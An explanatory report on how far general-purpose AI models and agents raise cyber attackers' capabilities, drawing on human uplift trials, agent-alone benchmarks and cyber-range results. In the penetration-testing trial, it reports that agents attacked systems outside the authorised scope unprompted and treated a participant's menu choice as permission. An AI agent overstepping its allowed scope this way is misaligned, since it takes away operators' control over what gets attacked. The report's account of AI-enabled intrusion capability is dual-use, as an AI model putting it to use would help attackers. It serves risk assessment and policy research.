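# How much general-purpose AI models help cyber intruders, and what publishing misuse cases does

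## What uplift means and how an intrusion proceeds

A general-purpose AI model handles many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software, and is not designed specially for hacking. A model that can write code, explain a technical manual and operate other programs can still help a person carry out an intrusion, meaning unauthorised entry into a computer system or manipulation of it. Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. People mainly use these models as chat assistants or agents. A chat assistant answers questions, and the user acts on the answers. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run tools and take many steps towards a goal, so it carries out much of the task itself.

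This raises two questions. The first is how much the models add to what an attacker could already do. The second is how open AI companies and security firms should be in misuse reports, which describe how someone used a model for harm. These reports warn defenders, but attackers may also learn from them, and how much to disclose is unsettled. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI developers and the teams who track hackers build a "widely accessible" database connecting AI misuse with malicious activity. Some hackers would presumably have access to it too.

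Both questions are about the difference between what an attacker achieves with some kind of help and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. Where help could matter depends on what an attacker has to do.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, a sequence of stages from studying a target to stealing data or causing damage. A common version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses this version to sort the ways attackers have tried to use AI.

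Suppose a thief wants a company's payroll records. The thief begins with reconnaissance, finding out who works there, what software the company runs, and which of its machines face the internet. Next comes weaponisation, which is preparing the means of attack, such as a malicious file or a false identity. Delivery is getting it to the target, often through a deceptive message. In the exploitation stage, the thief takes advantage of a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone can abuse. The code or procedure that abuses it is called an exploit. During installation, the thief leaves something behind that makes it possible to come back. Command and control is the channel through which the thief directs the compromised machine from outside. The last stage, "actions on objectives", is in this case finding the payroll records and copying them out.

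The records are probably not on the first machine the thief reaches, so the thief will have to move from that machine to others in the same network. This is called lateral movement, and the seven-stage chain has no separate stage for it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals (tactics) and the methods they use to achieve each goal (techniques), lists it separately. The chain shows the order of events and the catalogue gives more detail, so most work on AI and hacking uses one or both.

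A chat assistant mainly reduces the attacker's reading and writing. It can summarise public information about a company or a known flaw, write a fluent message in a language the attacker doesn't speak, fix a failing script, or pick out the valuable documents from a large pile of stolen ones. But the attacker still has to try each answer on the target, notice when it fails and ask again. An agent can do this itself, trying something, reading the result and trying the next thing, on many machines and through the night. An agent should therefore save the most work on repetitive tasks: looking for a way in, moving through the network and sifting data.

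How much a saving matters depends on the stage it affects. If the thief needs an hour to write the deceptive message and three weeks to get from the first machine to the payroll server, a model that writes the message in a minute barely shortens the intrusion. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage with significant hurdles a bottleneck. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce the money, time or rare skill that some stages have demanded. Finding a previously unknown flaw, for example, can take an expert months.

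An attack also fails if any one of its stages fails. Suppose an attack has four stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds one time in sixteen. A model that makes one stage certain to succeed doubles that to one in eight. But if another stage is nearly impossible for this attacker, the same help leaves the overall chance close to zero.

### Uplift, and what it is measured against

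Uplift is the change in what an attacker achieves with an AI model compared with the same attacker without it. As a sum:

uplift = outcome with the AI model − outcome at baseline

The baseline is what the attacker has in the comparison case, such as internet search only or an older model. The outcome can be anything an evaluator can measure, such as the share of attempts that succeed, the hours they take, or the number of targets one person can cover. The comparison has to be between the same attacker with and without the AI, because a skilled group that uses AI and gets in may well have got in without it. In that case the uplift on success is zero, even if the group used a model at every stage.

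Most of the disagreement is over the baseline. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts under each of three conditions. With internet search only, 10 succeed. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, 25 succeed. With a new closed model, available only through its developer's service, 30 succeed.

| Baseline | Successes at baseline | Successes with the new model | Difference |
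|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 10 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 20 percentage points |
| Open-weight model | 25 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 5 percentage points |

The new model's total uplift, what it adds over a search engine alone, is 20 percentage points. Its marginal uplift, what it adds over the best alternative the attacker already has, is 5 points. If the developer withheld the model, the attacker would lose only those 5 points. The best alternative depends on the attacker. Someone who doesn't know how to run an open-weight model still has only the search engine, so for them the marginal uplift is also 20 points.

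The differences are in percentage points because a ratio doesn't show how many more break-ins succeed. Going from 10 successes to 30 and going from 1 to 3 are both triplings, but the first adds twenty break-ins and the second adds two. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point about AI risk generally and recommends stating increases in absolute rather than relative terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

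Marginal comparisons avoid blaming a model for harm that attackers could have done with last year's tools. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that a difference in risk is easier to measure than the total, since catastrophes are rare and leave little data. But these comparisons can hide a growing risk if the baseline moves with each new model. In the invented example, suppose two later models reach 35 and 40 successes. Each adds only 5 points to the one before, but the gain over internet search rises from 20 points to 30. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that risk across the whole field can rise without anyone detecting it.

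*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two choices a pre-AI baseline and a post-AI baseline. The first is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. The second includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper notes that developers are inconsistent about specifying which one they use. This inconsistency shows in the cyber thresholds from their safety policies, which are listed in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Amazon's threshold is uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, and its entry includes no baseline.

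Some companies go further and treat a competitor's release as a reason to relax their protections. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might, for example, lower its own protections after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. This makes some sense on the numbers above, since strict protections on the new model prevent 5 successes in 100 rather than 20. But the company would need to know that the rival model really does score 25, and companies have trouble measuring even their own models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a worse possibility, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The reporting problem, at least, is easy to fix by stating the baseline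 and giving both figures.

The uplift from a misuse report is likewise what an attacker achieves after reading it, minus what that attacker would have achieved anyway. If criminals already widely knew the method, the report gives them almost no uplift, even if it is alarming to read.

### How evaluators get such numbers

There are broadly two ways to test how much an AI model helps an intruder. In a controlled trial, researchers give some people the model and others only existing resources, then compare how they do. In an agent test, evaluators give the AI a task and see how far it gets without human help. The two methods can produce quite different results for the same model, because a person may use it badly or may supply the judgement it lacks.

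Either kind of test needs a target that is legal to attack. A capture-the-flag challenge is a hacking exercise with a hidden piece of text that proves success. It is easy to score, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that the AI is given exactly what to look for, unlike in a real attack, and that its training data may include published solutions. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or agents attempt a multi-stage attack, including lateral movement. It is closer to a real company's network, although it may have no active defenders.

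Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit harmful use of a model. A score of 30 in 100 could describe a model with its safeguards on or off, and the same model can score very differently in the two cases. According to the Forum, developers often test before adding any safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release. The first test shows the most the model can do, and the later ones are closer to what a customer would get. This distinction is less reliable for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot monitor or cut off a copy that runs on someone else's machine.

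### Four kinds of gain

A success rate measures only part of what an attacker might gain from AI. AI could raise the chance that an attack works, but it could also let more people attack, let each of them attack more often, or make possible attacks that nobody could mount before.

AI can increase the number of victims without raising a criminal's success rate. A criminal who succeeds in 10 attempts out of 100, with or without AI, might use an agent to make 1,000 attempts in the time that 100 used to take. Uplift on the success rate would be zero, but the number of victims would rise from 10 to 100.

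*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes similar distinctions. It divides risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. "Volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attacks, "efficacy uplift" is a better chance of success, and "target uplift" is the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims. Target uplift falls between the third and fourth kinds described here. If a small gang becomes able to break into a bank, the attack is new for the gang, but a stronger group could have done it years ago.

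People often confuse what is new to the attacker with what is new to the world, partly because "capability" can refer to either. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attackers' growing use of software built around AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency credited this software with "an uplift in capability" but said the tools the agents operate provide "no new capability" for a typical attacker. The two statements are compatible because they refer to different kinds of gain. The agents worked faster, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, which is mostly a gain in volume and perhaps in success, but the weaknesses they exploited were old. The agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), similarly expects more speed, scale and efficiency,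 with attackers' goals largely unchanged.

An example of the fourth kind would be finding a flaw that experts had no realistic way of finding, or running an operation against so many targets at once that no organisation could have staffed it. People often cite the discovery of zero-days, vulnerabilities for which no security fix exists, and nearly every member of the Frontier Model Forum treats it as a major threshold. But human experts find zero-days too, so an AI that finds one has not necessarily done anything unprecedented.

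### Why novices, criminals and state teams gain differently

Attackers vary widely, and there is no reason to expect one uplift figure to apply to all of them. Murray and colleagues use a five-step scale that runs from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

A novice starts with almost no skill and so has the most room to improve. A chat assistant is good at supplying much of what a novice lacks, including explanations, working scripts and a sense of what to do next. Aguirre and colleagues distinguish "onboarding" uplift, which gives someone the basic skills and the motivation to carry on, from "execution" uplift, which is a boost across all the tasks. Onboarding uplift is very useful to a beginner but of no use to a professional. But a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer, and may get stuck at a later stage that the assistant cannot get them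 through.

Ordinary criminals already know how to break in but tend to lack time and money, so AI appeals to them as a way to carry out more attacks and write better deceptive messages. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, forecast that skilled criminals would find ways around models' safeguards and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would lift novices "from a low base". A novice's uplift may therefore depend less on their own skill with AI than on which tools they can buy.

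State teams already have experts, money and their own tools, so they may learn little from a general-purpose model. But they are best placed to adapt a model to their purposes, and according to the same assessment, only highly capable states would get the full potential out of AI in advanced operations in the near term. A small gain for a state team could matter more than a large one for other intruders, because of the targets state teams pursue.

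An earlier forecast, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), covered uplift at each stage of an intrusion. For deceptive messages and similar tricks, it expected "significant uplift" among the least skilled attackers and less among the rest. For lateral movement, it expected minimal uplift for the two more skilled groups and none for novices. These were expert judgements about the period to 2025, not measurements, and agents have since changed a good deal. Still, they suggest that a single figure for uplift would be misleading, because how much the same model helps could depend on the attacker's skill and the stage of the intrusion, ranging from a lot to not at all.

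It is also unclear which attackers' gains should cause the most concern. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh many novices, each slightly more dangerous, against one strong actor who gains the ability to carry out a very large attack. Companies' thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers. Few address well-resourced teams, which the Forum says may be the most capable of causing the greatest harm.

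## Trials that compare people with and without AI

To measure uplift for low-skilled attackers, researchers can recruit people with little skill, give a random half of them an AI model, and count how many in each half get into a practice system. The two groups should differ only in AI access and by chance, so any difference in results too large to be chance is uplift. This is a randomised controlled trial, the method used to test drugs, and in AI policy it is often called a "human uplift study".

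In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in any field. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. Six were about biology, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons.

### What each step can distort

Researchers can't reasonably recruit criminals, so they use stand-ins such as students, security staff or technical volunteers, who have different motives. A volunteer may give up where someone expecting a ransom would carry on. Eligibility rules also affect the results. In 2024 Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model with its own employees. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that 141 people volunteered, 97 were eligible and 62 finished, half of them experts in offensive security and half not. Eligible volunteers had to be familiar with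 a Linux terminal, the text window in which users type commands. Even the "novices" were therefore technically competent, and the trial could show little about people who have never used a terminal.

Trials usually group people by skill, since an average over everyone could hide a large gain for beginners. This makes each group smaller and its results less certain. Skill at using AI is separate from skill at hacking. One expert told Paskov and colleagues to expect little uplift for someone who has never used generative AI, but perhaps more for the same person after six months of learning to use it.

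In Meta's trial, everyone spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different ones with the search engine and Llama. Comparing people with themselves, rather than with a separate group without AI, removes the differences between people, which is useful in a small trial. But the AI hour always came second, so the result mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of an hour's practice, and perhaps of tiredness. Randomising the order would have avoided this.

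When a trial has a separate comparison group, people in that group may secretly use AI. This is easier than it is for placebo patients in a drug trial to get the drug, because people can just open a chatbot in another window. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the comparison group uses it. That group then succeeds 25% of the time, and the measured uplift is 15 points instead of 20. Researchers can block websites or monitor what people use. Some let people admit to cheating afterwards without penalty, so that the researchers can drop their data.

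Participants also know whether they have AI, since there is no placebo chatbot, and those who have it may try harder because they expect to succeed. The AI itself can change during the trial. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model refused many more requests after an update. In a three-month trial, early and late participants could in effect be using different products.

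A trial can only cover a few of the ways into a network, so finding no uplift on one of them is weak evidence about the rest. The time limit can also distort the results. If AI only makes people faster, some will finish within eight hours who would otherwise have needed twelve, which will count as a higher success rate even though a real attacker with weeks to spare might have succeeded without AI. A tight limit can also hide uplift if beginners spend most of the day learning to use the AI. The tasks must also be neither too hard nor too easy, because AI can't make a visible difference if nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds.

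At the end of a trial, researchers run a statistical test to calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they saw. If the answer is below 5%, they usually call the result statistically significant. With many comparisons, a few will pass by luck, so careful researchers set a stricter standard.

### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned a trial from RAND, a nonprofit research institute, to learn about attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which together made up three complete attack chains. Half of the participants had leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.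 *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that these participants used the models as chat assistants and had eight hours.

Most differences between people with and without AI in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

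A trial with too few participants can fail to find a significant difference even when AI helped. Suppose, as an invented example, that 19 of 40 novices with AI finished the attack chain, compared with 12 of 40 without it. That gap of about 18 points is large and may well be real. But another 80 novices would have produced a somewhat different gap, and the true effects compatible with this result range from about −4 to +39 points (the 95% confidence interval). The range includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes gains that would more than double the success rate.

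Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In the invented example, if AI truly added 18 points, a trial of that size would have less than a four in ten chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Researchers usually aim for eight in ten, which would take about 115 novices in each group, or 230 in total. The RAND trial had fewer people than that across all skill levels.

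Showing that uplift is small takes a different kind of test, because "a difference test cannot show that two groups are the same" (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Humans vs. Machines*, compared AI agents with human analysts. They fixed in advance a margin they would treat as unimportant, then checked whether the agents could plausibly be worse than the humans by more than that. The same approach would work for uplift. If a government decided it could tolerate an uplift of 10 points, the invented result above would not be reassuring, because it is compatible with an uplift of 39.

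The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it subtracts one difference from another (18 minus 5), and so has the uncertainty of both. Aguirre and colleagues call it "limited evidence" and suggest that it may reflect a levelling of skills, which other studies have also found.

The harder chains are more informative about the size of the uplift, because almost nobody with AI finished them, and uplift on completion can't be larger than the success rate with AI. If none of 40 people with AI succeed, for example, the true rate for people like them is probably below about 7%. So on those tasks, people below expert level had very little chance of completing an attack in eight hours, even with chat assistants from 2025.

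AI may still have got novices further along. They gained most on the first questions in each chain. This is "onboarding" uplift, meaning a gain in basic skills and motivation. Outside a trial, a curious teenager might gain both, but a criminal who wants money already has the motivation and might gain only the skills.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times make the AI group look slower, and the comparison understates how much AI helped.

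Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those (about one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards on. Refusals made participants less efficient, but the trial can't show how much the safeguards reduced uplift, because it had no third group using the same models without safeguards.

### Professional testers with an agent

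A trial published in November 2026 had a much clearer result. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They matched 40 participants into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave AI to one member of each pair. Matching makes it less likely that one group is stronger by chance. The participants were mainly practitioners. In each group of 20, 13 had sustained or extensive experience and only one was at the lowest of the four experience levels.

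Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of a simulated company network, which had an outer zone facing the internet and three internal networks behind a firewall. Participants knew only one entry address and which parts of the network they had permission to test. The AI group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other group could not use any language model. Two experts graded each proven security finding, from 1 point for information with no demonstrated harm to 8 for complete control of a target.

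The mean score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without. The medians were even further apart, at 56.5 and 13, because a few strong performers raised the mean of the group without AI. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher. If AI made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 2,500 repetitions of the trial.

All 40 participants got a foothold in the outer zone, so AI gave no uplift at that step. Of the 20 participants with AI, 13 reached the internal networks, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. The three who got in without AI averaged findings on 8 targets each, about the same as the 7.77 for those who got in with it. Three people are too few to prove much, but AI seems to have helped most with crossing from the outer zone to the internal networks, which was the bottleneck in this attack.

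The highest score, 158, came from someone without AI, while the highest with AI was 135. The group without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 entered through the same web application. If the company had fixed that application, it might have kept out most of the AI users, at least for a while. Two of the three people who got in without AI used a network gateway that nobody with AI managed to exploit.

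Participants with AI were also far more likely to act against systems they had no permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without AI. The group with AI took 505 such actions in total, and the group without it took 8. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but even without those four and their matched partners, 11 of 16 participants with AI took such actions, compared with 2 of 16 without it. In some cases the agent found a new part of the network and began testing it unprompted. In another, a participant chose an option from the agent's list, and the agent treated this as permission. Unauthorized testing is a serious legal and practical problem for professional testers. Criminals already act without permission, but an agent that behaved this way would presumably still give them less control over what gets attacked, and perhaps a higher chance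 of setting off alarms.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone once, with the same model, scope and testing budget. It made 22 findings and scored 76, above the average of either human group, but never got into the internal networks. They conclude that going deeper remained difficult without a person. That may be right, but one run is weak evidence for it. Seven of the 20 people who had the agent's help didn't get inside either, so an agent working alone with the same chance of success would still fail about one time in three.

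The records of what participants did are better evidence that people contributed something. The agent working alone kept attacking one application in the outer zone and continued to make findings there. One participant, whose agent had stalled on the same application, sent it to a different one, and the agent then reached the internal networks. Another participant accepted the agent's report that no promising routes remained and stopped. A third got a similar report, asked for a wider search, and also reached the internal networks.

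Participants who stepped in more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70 (1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't prove that stepping in raised their scores, since better testers may step in more, and testers have more to decide when an attack is going well. Having the agent didn't guarantee a high score. Two participants each used about 500 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but one scored 12 and the other 135.

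The results are for one network and one AI set-up. The baseline is also a little artificial. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used AI for this work in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, the group without AI lost a familiar tool, which may have made them slower than testers who had never had it. Because that group had no AI at all, the 50 points measure total uplift, not this agent's marginal uplift over other agents.

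### Novices and experts reading unfamiliar software

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Defenders use it to understand malicious software, and attackers can use it to find flaws to exploit. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts, recruited in 2024 and 2025. Each person analysed two small programs, using AI on one of them, chosen at random so that practice did not systematically favour the AI. The AI tool, an add-on to the analysis software, could summarise a piece of code, suggest names for its parts, recognise common algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions in a chat window.

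The main outcome was the comprehension rate, a score for understanding the program divided by the time taken. The rate rose by about 98% for novices, which brought them level with the experts, whose rate barely changed. As in the RAND trial, this doesn't prove that experts gained nothing, especially since there were only 24 of them. A person could also double their rate without understanding the program any better, by getting the same score in half the time.

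According to a summary of the project by EURECOM, the French research centre where one of its authors works, experts saved time on well-known algorithms but often spent it on the unfamiliar parts of the program. In about 20% of sessions, people followed a false lead from the AI, such as a flaw that didn't exist, and took up to twice as long. The feature that looked for vulnerabilities, which an intruder would probably care about most, was the only one whose use was associated with lower understanding. It may not have been the cause, since people who were already stuck may have used it more. The team sees a parallel in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced software developers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

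Basque and colleagues acknowledge that their programs were limited in scale and that participants rated their own expertise. Participants also couldn't run the programs to see what they did, as analysts often do in practice. Understanding a program is only one part of an attack, and a novice who reads code as quickly as an expert may still not know how to move through a network.

### Why the results differ

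| Trial | People | Help from AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | Chat assistants from 2025 | On the easiest chain, 18 points more for novices and 5 for technical participants, mostly not significant; almost nobody finished the harder chains |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 people with penetration testing experience | An agent from 2026 | 13 of 20 reached the internal networks with AI, and 3 of 20 without |
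| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices and 24 experts | Analysis add-on with chat, 2024 to 2025 | Comprehension rate up about 98% for novices, little changed for experts |

Neither the time limit nor the size of the trials explains the difference between the first two results. Both trials allowed eight hours. Yu and colleagues had about a quarter as many participants as RAND and still found a significant effect, because the effect was so large. A gain of 50 points would have been hard to miss among RAND's 157 participants.

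Task design probably explains some of the difference. Aguirre and colleagues counted completed chains, while Yu and colleagues gave points for each finding, and so captured partial progress. But reaching the internal networks was also an all-or-nothing outcome, and the gap between testers with and without an agent was large there. The difficulty of the tasks seems more important. RAND's harder chains were beyond nearly all of its participants. In the other trial, a few testers could reach the internal networks alone and most could with an agent, and uplift is easiest to see in tasks of that difficulty.

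Refusals could also have widened the gap. They interrupted half of RAND's AI users, whereas Yu and colleagues chose their set-up partly to allow authorised testing without frequent interruptions. But refusals are unlikely to be the main reason people failed RAND's harder chains, because the other half of the AI users reported none and almost nobody in either half finished. People who got further may have asked for more sensitive help and so met more refusals, which complicates the comparison between the halves. A cleaner test would give some participants a model with safeguards and others the same model without them.

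Differences in skill don't explain the results well. Basque and colleagues found that novices gained and experts barely did, and RAND's figures suggest a similar pattern. But the experienced testers had the largest gain in breaking into a network, which wouldn't be expected if AI mainly helped beginners. This may be because the kind of help differed. A chat assistant mostly supplies knowledge, which experts already have. An agent also does some of the work, which is useful even to an expert with only eight hours to test a whole network. The testing trial had almost no beginners, though, so it can't show whether a novice with the same agent would have gained more or less than a professional.

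Figures from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, seem to conflict with RAND's. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day competition with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the other teams overall, and 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams. Among the weaker teams, those with AI were 12.5% slower than those without, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

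This was not a trial, because nobody assigned the AI at random. A team that can set up an agent and enter a competition with it is probably more skilled or more committed than the average team. Ranking teams by their results makes the comparison even less reliable, because a weak team that does well with AI moves up and no longer counts as weak. The AI teams left at the bottom are the ones for which it didn't work. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the company's own report on the data, stresses that the data come from a live competition with professional-grade challenges. The tasks are more realistic as a result, but the two groups of teams still aren't comparable.

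The remaining explanations are that the models improved and that people used them differently. These are difficult to separate because RAND tested chat assistants from 2025, while Yu and colleagues tested an agent from 2026. Sperisen and colleagues later found that newer models working as agents could solve the challenges from the RAND trial, but they had changed both the model and the way it was used. Doria and colleagues also changed both. They found that three models from 2026, working as agents, did about as well as the best human analysts on the two reverse-engineering programs. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving some groups an older model and others a newer one, with each model used as a chat assistant in one group and as an agent in another.

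*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour university hacking competition in which 41 of the players had an AI assistant. Agents also worked alone on the same 17 new challenges. There was no group without AI, so the study doesn't measure uplift, but it does show where people got stuck. They were often held back more by how they used the model than by what it could do. They gave it too little context or wrote poor instructions, and less skilled players kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer. Some beginners used the assistant to learn what they were missing, and solved challenges that would otherwise have been beyond them. People with little hacking knowledge but plenty of experience with AI also got competitive scores.

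An agent can avoid much of this, because it writes its own instructions and sees the results directly. The strongest agent would have come second among the human teams. But Tang and colleagues found that all of the agent designs did about equally badly with weaker models. So moving from chat to agents probably adds a lot only once the model is good enough. That would fit the weak results with chat assistants in 2025 and the much stronger results with an agent in 2026.

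## Tests of AI agents working alone

An agent test does not compare people who have AI with people who do not, but its result is still evidence about uplift. If an agent can carry out an attack given only a goal, a person who knows nothing about hacking can presumably give it the same goal and get a similar result. That person's uplift is roughly the agent's success rate minus their own success rate without the agent, and for a difficult attack their own rate is close to zero.

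Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, while a novice without it succeeds in 2 and an expert in 60. If both just start the agent and wait, the novice gains 78 percentage points and the expert gains 20. The expert might gain more by steering the agent, as some of the professional testers in Yu and colleagues' trial seem to have done, so the agent's solo score is closer to a minimum for a skilled user. For a novice it may be slightly too high, since a novice can set the wrong goal or stop the agent too early.

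This reasoning assumes that the novice can get the model and pay to run it, but developers offer some of the most capable models only to approved customers. It also assumes that the model won't refuse the task, although evaluators often switch off its safeguards before testing it, and that the practice target resembles a real one, which usually has someone monitoring it. Who set up the agent also matters, because a professional evaluator may, without noticing, make good choices where a beginner would get stuck.

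### RAND's retest

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code running on two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the fees for all the challenges totalled less than US$20. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person did little beyond dealing with frozen processes.

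Almost nobody in the human trial finished the harder challenges. On those, a novice who can get the agent running could therefore see nearly the largest possible improvement over either internet search or a 2025 chat assistant. Access and cost are minor obstacles, since RAND used publicly available models and spent about the price of a pizza.

RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks, and adds that chatbots can help with the installation. This is the weaker part of the inference, because no novices took part in the retest. The conclusion is plausible, but a beginner might not recognise a frozen process or know what to do about it, and only a trial with beginners would show how often this matters.

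One agent also found and used work that a different AI model had left on the target, so at least one of the times and costs is lower than it would have been from a clean start. Outside a test, the same behaviour could be a problem for organisations that don't fully clean up after a break-in, because the next intruder's agent may continue from where the last one stopped.

Sperisen and colleagues go further and say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The retest supports this only in part. Every challenge has a solution by design, whereas a real attacker doesn't know in advance whether a given company has left a way in, but can try many companies.

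### Time horizons

Results on a fixed set of challenges show what one model could do at one time. To track progress, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on 80% reliability.

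AISI tests models on short, self-contained tasks, each requiring a skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks and works out the task length at which the model would still succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of human expert work. The figure is an average over quite different tasks, and AI fails at some things that people do quickly.

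In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster one. Two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

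The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's measurements of general software tasks give a similar figure, 4.2 months. There is much less evidence for long tasks. Only six tasks in the collection take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI timed few people on each. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't show how long a task would have to be before it failed.

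A model with a 16-minute horizon saves an expert about a quarter of an hour per task, minus the time spent explaining the task to it. It also lets a novice do tasks they could never have done themselves. Once horizons reach several hours, the time saved becomes considerable for experts too.

A cyberattack can fail at any stage, so an agent that does well on separate tasks may still fail to complete a whole attack. AISI therefore also tests agents on cyber ranges.

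### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take data from a protected database, which requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from this range and groups the steps into nine milestones, so an agent gets credit for partial progress.

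Until April 2026, no model had finished the 32-step simulated attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulations of this kind. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which models an attack on an organisation that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

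AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds in 3 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 may be partly luck. Completing Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. It also shows that a model's capability can change between versions with the same name, which makes the model harder to use as a baseline.

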